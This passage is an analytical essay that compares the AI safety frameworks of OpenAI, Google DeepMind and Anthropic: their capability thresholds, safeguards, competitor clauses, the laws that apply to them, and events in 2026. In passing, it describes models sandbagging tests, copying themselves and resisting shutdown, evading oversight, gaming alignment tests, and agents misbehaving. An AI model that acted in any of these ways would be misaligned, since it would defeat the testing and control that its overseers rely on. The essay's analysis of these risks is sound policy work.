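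But OpenAI sets the Critical standard itself, and hadn't yet set one when it published the framework. Under a literal reading, the halt ends once the company has described suitable safeguards, even if it hasn't built them. Another passage does require safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so OpenAI may not have intended the literal reading.

It is also unclear how confident OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't address the level of assurance, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

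OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Top management can reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. So the company has fixed who decides, but final authority still follows rank, as in Burns and Stalker's mechanistic firms.

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five conditions, one of which is that the company can measure it. Dangers that don't qualify go into a research category, where the responses are looser. For example, if a model can copy itself and resist shutdown, the listed response is to move that danger into the tracked group. This arrangement allows the flexible investigation that poorly understood dangers require, but it also puts weaker constraints on releasing models that pose them.

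OpenAI has a more useful rule for models that hide their abilities during tests. Testers should either draw out the real ability or assume a cautious upper limit for it. If a model scores 35%, but testers catch it holding back and think it could score as high as 60%, OpenAI would treat its score as 60%. The company can apply this rule without knowing what future models will be like, but someone has to notice the deception first.

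### If a competitor is less careful

All three companies make an allowance for competitors with weaker safeguards, but they set different conditions for using it. OpenAI can relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

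Google DeepMind has more freedom. It recommends a security level for each threshold, but it can accept a lower one that matches the protection other companies give similar models. For example, the recommended level for a model that reaches the biology threshold is 2+, which adds defenses against insiders and well-resourced criminals to level 2. If competitors guarded similar models at level 2, Google could decide that level 2 was enough. The clause that allows this doesn't require an announcement or a board vote. Google can also accept weaker security if it thinks the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

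Google's warning system is flexible too. An alert threshold sits below each main threshold and prompts a closer look at any model that reaches it. If staff decide that the model is still far from the main threshold and the risks are acceptable, they can move the alert threshold as part of their response. That makes sense if the alert was badly placed, but a company could keep moving it with each new model.

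The April revision made Google's framework stricter in other ways, raising the recommended security for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation to level 2+. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it also added tracked levels, which call for an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a danger becomes severe. One applies to models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control.

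Anthropic no longer needs an exception to continue, because it has to delay a model in only two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally advanced model, and it lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own protections are worse than theirs. Neither duty applies if one careless competitor is close behind, or if Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing.

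### Three limits on the speed of AI research

All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers progress twice as fast if one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. Its example uses effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in training methods. If ordinary progress multiplied effective compute by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

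OpenAI sets its Critical level at progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months, or at an AI research scientist better than any human. Its example is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, completed in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Anthropic uses a different baseline, the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research. If it used OpenAI's baseline instead, its threshold would correspond to a 10-week generation, compared with four weeks for OpenAI's.

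Anthropic's threshold is therefore probably easier to cross, but crossing it has milder consequences. Anthropic has to address the crossing in a Risk Report and may need an outside review, whereas OpenAI has to halt development. Karnofsky's argument about findings with serious consequences suggests that OpenAI's staff will be more reluctant to decide that a model has crossed the line. OpenAI's factor of five leaves less room for argument than Anthropic's factor of two, which might partly offset that reluctance. Google DeepMind gives no number. Once AI has "substantially" accelerated progress, the company recommends stronger security, and a governance body has to accept the remaining risk, based on a safety case, before any release or high-risk internal use, but not before further development.

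A numerical threshold still needs interpretation. Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. In April it clarified that AI progress had to double, not its researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research while other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged, because it wanted to detect an accelerating loop. Anthropic acknowledged in the July changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

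### Anthropic from version 2.2 to version 3.4

The summary of version 2.2, in force from May 2025, described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards (Anthropic). By then the company had loosened several details. The 2023 policy had specified how much computing power testers should use to draw out a model's abilities and how large a safety margin they should leave. Anthropic dropped both figures in 2024, explaining that such methods go out of date and that nobody could yet predict the right margin. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level one level ahead.

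The 2026 revisions loosened the content further but made some procedures firmer.

| Question | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What if the safeguards aren't ready? | No training or release without adequate protection, though temporary measures could count | Anthropic decides, except where its conditional duties to delay apply |
| What protects more capable future models? | Required safeguards attached to thresholds | Strong arguments for safety, recommended to the whole industry |
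| When does a full assessment take place? | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements made after initial training | Every three to six months, in a published Risk Report |
| What about models used only inside the company? | No separate deadline for a public analysis | A public analysis within 30 days of finding that one poses significantly more risk |
| Who must approve an argument that relies on competitors' risk? | No special approval of this kind | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the argument plays a major role |

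Anthropic says that a specific list of controls for future models proved "overly rigid". It still promises to maintain its current protections against biological and chemical weapons, including filters at least as good as the first ones it introduced. The policy is more definite about existing safeguards than about those that more dangerous models would need, which fits Karnofsky's view that companies can't foresee the right ones.

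Outsiders can easily check whether Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on schedule. But a report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, and the next may not appear for six months, so a reader could be relying on information that is about seven months old. Anthropic therefore also has to analyze a newly released model separately if it is significantly more capable than those whose risks the company has already analyzed in public.

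The rule for internal models has a weaker trigger. The 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that a model poses significantly more risk, not when staff start using it. If staff use a model for ten weeks before Anthropic makes that determination, Anthropic could publish more than 14 weeks after they first used it and still meet its deadline. Brown and Eisenhardt's warning about processes that wait for an event applies here.

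The policy requires an outside review only when the trust asks for one, or when a report on a "highly capable" model leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't properly judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for AI research. But the company's November announcement rested on expected future models, as Zinner notes, so the policy doesn't clearly settle whether Anthropic had a highly capable model at the time.

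The timing of a required review also limits what it can do. The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any plans based on it, then send it to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers may not receive the report until a week later, and Anthropic asks them to comment within a further 30 days. They can criticize the decision publicly but cannot block it. Anthropic wants to move toward finishing these reviews before the board considers a report, and says it may later require this.

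At least 200 Anthropic employees see each report without the redactions in the public version. Before July, all employees with regular clearance did. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some material. Employees can report violations anonymously, and at least one person who receives these complaints is an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

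About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The policy limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an auditor could confirm that every report came out on time and went to the right people without assessing whether its conclusions were sound. The external reviews are supposed to examine the reasoning, but they happen less regularly.

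Even the firm rule for changing Anthropic's policy has not kept the policy stable. The board must approve every change, and Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic changed the policy this way five times in 2026. The rule makes changes visible but doesn't make them difficult if the executives and the board agree.

### How researchers have assessed the frameworks

In the most detailed scoring study, from December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes, reduces and assigns responsibility for risks.

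The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company could reach 52% by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion, which would be a large improvement but still well short of the standard. Hardly any company put a number on the risk it would accept, specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, or had a systematic way to look for unknown dangers.

METR's survey of the same number of companies gives a more favorable impression because it lists common features without grading them. Most of the frameworks set capability thresholds, promise to protect model weights, and describe conditions for stopping release or development. They also provide for accountability and for updates as companies learn more. The two studies are compatible because a company can include a clause about stopping, which METR would count as a common element, but word it so loosely that it earns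 few points from Stelling and colleagues.

Both studies cover Anthropic's policy before version 3.0 and Google's before version 3.1, so neither shows how the current versions would score. Anthropic would presumably lose points for removing the pause commitment and might gain some for its reporting rules.

A supporter of flexible judgment could also object to the scoring. Companies score higher for specifying things in advance, so a deliberately flexible framework will score badly even if the company makes excellent decisions. This objection is fair if the scores are used to measure safety, but weaker if they are used to measure how much an outsider can hold a company to, which is the purpose of a published commitment.

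### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, test their models, choose safeguards, protect model weights and handle risks from internal use. They must also review the framework every year and publish any significant change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

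California's law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's own framework starts much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The law therefore sets how severe a danger companies must address, but lets them decide where to put the thresholds and which safeguards are good enough.

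The law is most specific about deadlines. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have gone further by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In Kaplow's terms this ban was a standard, because a court would have decided afterward what was unreasonable, but it would have applied regardless of what a company's framework said. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

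The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful general-purpose models. Companies can follow a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The Code names four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

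For these dangers, a company must define measurable risk levels, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must leave a safety margin, and it may go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. It must also send its framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and use independent evaluators unless an exception applies. The company defines acceptable risk itself, but the AI Office can question its definition. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the underlying law up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

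The Code sets out this process in enough detail for METR to base a sample policy for an imaginary company mainly on it. That policy, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), still leaves some sections as placeholders.

The Code has also affected which dangers companies cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets the new laws, has risk tiers for all four of the Code's dangers, while its Preparedness Framework has no tracked category for manipulation or for loss of control as such. The legal requirement therefore added coverage, though OpenAI could still decide where to put the tiers.

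Companies now often keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while a newer document applies the relevant parts of that framework to legal requirements. Anthropic handles its duties under California's SB 53 in a separate compliance framework and doesn't use the law's definition of catastrophic risk in its own policy. This separation lets a company make voluntary promises without risking a fine for breaking them. It also means a company might break a promise in its better-known policy without violating the document that California enforces.

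## What companies did as models neared their thresholds

### Stronger safeguards without proof

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which it was using for the first time. The company could no longer rule out that a model crossed the threshold for helping novices make biological or chemical weapons, as it had for every earlier model, though it had not established that Opus 4 did. In one test, participants who wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon using only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also used Opus 4 scored 63%. However, someone with a good plan may still fail in the laboratory.

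No test score settled whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so Anthropic had to use judgment. A fixed rule about the burden of proof made the decision easier. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from October 2024 staff had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold, whereas Challenger's engineers had been expected to show that launching was unsafe. When staff could no longer make that case for Opus 4, the stricter protections became the default.

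Anthropic also says it could introduce the protections alone and at reasonable cost. As in the earlier calculation, a modest probability of danger is enough to justify an inexpensive precaution. This decision doesn't show what the company would have done if it had to pause for a long time because of the same doubt.

Supporters of gates can object that Anthropic changed the insider rule eight days before the release. Anthropic's stated reason was that the biological danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak is more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it some months earlier.

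OpenAI made a similar decision that July. It treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its early warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. OpenAI took the same precaution over cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The three companies word their frameworks quite differently, but each responded to doubt by adding protection and releasing the model. These decisions were probably easier because none of them kept a product off the market.

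Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. But it took precautions while still unsure of the danger, and it had not foreseen that this uncertainty would make a weak case to outsiders. A company can put filters on its own model because it can't rule out a danger, but it needs stronger evidence to persuade a legislature to restrict everyone. This is a problem for people who want to slow the whole industry, because they have the greatest need to persuade governments and other companies.

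### A laboratory trial that settled little

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly. This put the company in what Karnofsky calls the grey zone, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. To find out more, Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but it called the results ambiguous.

Its description fits *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone. From June to August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

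| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row represents about four people with AI and five without, so the difference means very little. The difference in growing cells fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

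A trial of this size had little chance of settling the question. If AI doubled the share of novices who complete the whole sequence, from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers with about 76 people in each group would have less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. To raise that chance to 80%, they would need more than 600 participants.

The results also came from models that were old by the time the researchers published them in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. If models had improved at the rate METR measured for software, they could by then handle tasks more than three times as long as when the trial began. Biology may have progressed at a different rate, but Anthropic says the delay was one of the main reasons the results remained ambiguous.

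The default matters more here than the choice between a gate and a committee. Given these results, a gate that blocks a model only when a trial finds significant help would let the model through, but a gate that blocks a model until a trial rules out a doubling would stop it. Experts using their judgment could combine the trial with the quick tests, though they could also choose whichever evidence suited them. Slower development would have kept the results relevant for longer, but a trial of 153 people would still have been too small.

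### Nine versions in less than three years

Anthropic's changelog shows how often the company had to correct its rules once it started using them. The table lists the most relevant changes in each version.

| Version | Effective date | Days since previous version | Relevant changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 392 | Replaced preset tests with a written case; added a threshold for AI research |
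| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | 167 | Split the AI research threshold in two; added one for help to state weapons programs |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 44 | Excluded more insiders from the security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 286 | Dropped the pause commitment; introduced Risk Reports and the Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | 37 | Redefined the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | 27 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
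| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | 27 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | 43 | Redefined the AI research threshold again; reduced the number of staff who see unredacted reports |

Six of the eight revisions changed a capability threshold, which supports Karnofsky's claim that nobody can write good thresholds years ahead. He had needed a year to get version 3.0, but over the next four and a half months Anthropic revised the policy about every 34 days. Anthropic could now correct mistakes quickly, which is what supporters of flexible judgment want.

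Anthropic corrected some of its rules after seeing how they worked in practice. Its first policy required testing every three months, and the company found that this pushed teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Not every revision loosened the policy. Version 3.1 added that the company might pause even where its rules didn't require it, and version 3.2 gave the trust more power over outside reviews.

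But it was hard for outsiders to follow one danger over time. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers February to July, when the company used three definitions of the AI research threshold. A supporter of a few firm rules might suggest revising the policy on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year, with emergency changes in between only if they make it stricter. The company could still learn from its mistakes, and nobody would have to wonder why a threshold changed in a particular week.

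### A danger missing from the thresholds

According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), Anthropic had discovered by March 2026 that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state. In April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic released a successor with safeguards to the public in June.

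None of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cyberattacks. Two cover biological and chemical weapons, one covers misaligned models in important roles, and one covers automated research. If Anthropic had followed only these thresholds, it could have released Mythos to everyone. Its staff held the model back because they recognized a danger the thresholds didn't cover.

This is probably the best evidence for flexible judgment in the record. Supporters of gates can answer that Anthropic had chosen to leave cyberattacks off the list. OpenAI's framework tracks them and would have required safeguards for a model like Mythos. Supporters can also point out that holding the model back was relatively easy, because Anthropic could still work with large customers and the public waited only a few months.

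### How fast is twice as fast?

Anthropic's AI research threshold caused more trouble than the others. A model can meet it in two ways. The first is to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Zinner reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close to this. The second depends on the pace of progress across models, not on what any single model can do.

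For the second way, progress has to be twice as fast as each of two baselines. One is the pace Anthropic would expect today without much help from AI. The other is the fastest pace it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much.

| Situation | Pace now | Expected pace now without AI | Twice as fast as both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other sources of progress dry up and AI makes up for them | 1.0 | 0.4 | No, it is 2.5 times the expected pace but no faster than before |
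| Extra computing power accounts for part of the gain | 2.1 | 1.2 | No, it is 2.1 times the earlier pace but only 1.75 times the expected one |
| AI accounts for nearly all the gain | 2.1 | 1.0 | Yes |

Even in the third case, the trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration. The July revision settled the first case.

The clarification is sensible, but the company made it one week before July 15, the date the August Risk Report used for assessing its models. METR later thought the models might have crossed the threshold by then. Nothing suggests that the revision changed the result, because the argument was about whether overall progress had doubled, not whether AI had merely prevented a slowdown.

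Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the August report was less certain than the public one. Its central estimate of the overall acceleration was just under two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely below that estimate than above it, but found it plausible that the figure exceeded two. METR, whose own estimate was 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

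So a case like the model scoring 48% against a limit of 50% had come up in practice. With a strict gate at two, 1.97 would pass, although nobody could measure progress that precisely. Saying "less than two" was accurate but hid how close the company was to the threshold. A warning level of 1.5 would have started a review while there was still time to prepare. Anthropic's policy says that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds with milder requirements, but version 3.4 includes none for AI research.

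Better tests might not have helped much. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of all 186 pages of the report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low but was much less confident in that rating, because models had already reached the top of its best task-based tests.

### Three stock market filings

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compares three versions of the same paragraph. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it admitted that this had already happened, and said it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

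The policy allows this because its condition is that the company "observe or expect" a doubling. Zinner defends that wording, arguing that a company that waits for test scores to reveal faster progress will decide too late, because researchers will already have done the work that produced it. But forecasts are harder to check than scores. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing them.

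Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors therefore seem to have learned of the finding from a legal filing before the company told readers of its safety policy. This is a modest argument for binding rules. Securities law gave Anthropic a strong reason to disclose what it knew, although nobody required it to stop anything.

A week later the company took another step. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its policy, the day before its shares began trading. Techkoll doesn't identify the part. The likeliest candidate is the set of measures attached to the AI research threshold, since that was the threshold Anthropic had just declared met. For that threshold, Anthropic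 promises to:

- complete significant research projects on unusually strong security,
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats,
- systematically examine its models' behavior, including by studying their internal workings,
- become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty program,
- publish its progress on all of these, with review by at least one outside expert.

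These are substantial tasks, but none of them requires a pause. Some were also well under way by the November 10 filing, and Anthropic had reached the jailbreak goal five weeks earlier, on October 6. This could mean that the company had prepared early, as supporters of gates hope companies will, or that it had required little of itself beyond what it already planned to do.

The old policy could have required a pause at this point, but the new one did not. On November 18, the Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself. The signers included psychologist Steven Pinker and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improvement gave the company a competitive advantage.

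### Slower training and a hold on releases

By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). They did so after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, not because a test result had crossed a published threshold. Cotra does not mention a similar step by Google DeepMind, although the company's chief executive had supported the call for a slower pace.

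OpenAI promises in its framework to halt at the Critical level, but Altman attributed the company's training pause to July's security breach. The breach led the company to pause when its test results had not. People who favor judgment can say that OpenAI responded to real evidence without waiting for a formal finding, but the company responded only after the damage had occurred.

On November 30, three weeks after publishing the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco reports that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. The pause was close to what critics of version 3.0 had feared the company would never do.

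The hold is only weak evidence that a company will stop when it needs to. Anthropic's leaders had just told investors that AI research was speeding up, had sold shares to the public and were asking Congress for a law to slow everyone down. A visible sacrifice helped them make that case. They might decide differently if they were short of money or a competitor had just overtaken them.

A company that holds back general release can still train models, give them to selected customers and use them for its own research. The AI research threshold is about that last use, since a model can help build its successor without the public ever seeing it. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers internal research use, but only briefly. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built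 safely.

A company with firmer rules could have announced the same hold but also named the person who would decide when to end it, stated what that person must find before releases resume, and kept the models in-house until then. Anthropic could add such rules to a pause it has already chosen without predicting anything about future models. The rules would also give outsiders something to check if the hold ended suddenly after a competitor's launch.

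### What outside reviewers could confirm

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning several times in 2026 and has often found its conclusions more convincing than its arguments for them. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

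In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is notes. The estimate depends heavily on Anthropic's claim that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did, Anthropic thinks its defenses would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so outsiders might want to check its argument. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this is a questionable check because Claude's own trustworthiness is at issue.

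METR published its own review of this chapter on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was probably low, but mainly because those models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because they trusted the company's safeguards or the way it trains models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

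This agreement is much less reassuring than it sounds, because an argument based on a model's limited ability gets weaker with every release, while one based on good safeguards could still hold for a stronger model. The review also appeared 97 days after the date it described, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks later.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't independently confirm its account of how the company trains and monitors its models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions after hearing from the company. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

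In the assessment of AI research that followed on November 5, METR saw far more private data but had to leave out most of what mattered. In both cases, the private material was less reassuring than the public report, and Anthropic let METR say so publicly. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each redaction, but someone who read only the public versions would have been too optimistic both times.

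Public accounts also omit some detail. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. According to Brinsa, most of METR's staff on the project made a narrower judgment, that the models were probably improving about twice as fast at well-specified tasks, which are the easiest kind to measure.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can act as a check at all, arguing that it has too few staff, that it is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

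Anthropic's rule for required reviews is less strict than that. It excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or who are related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone there. It does not exclude friends or people who share a building. Still, METR has published several findings that were probably unwelcome to Anthropic, so its closeness to the company has not made it a reliable ally. METR's lack of authority is a harder problem to answer, because it can tell the public that an argument is weak but can't hold back a model until the company improves the argument.

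Cotra thinks people are talking about verifying companies' safety claims before the companies have made claims precise enough to verify. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to pass them. Even an independent auditor with full access and legal powers would face these problems. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence about risk so that many researchers can debate what it means and standards can develop from that debate.
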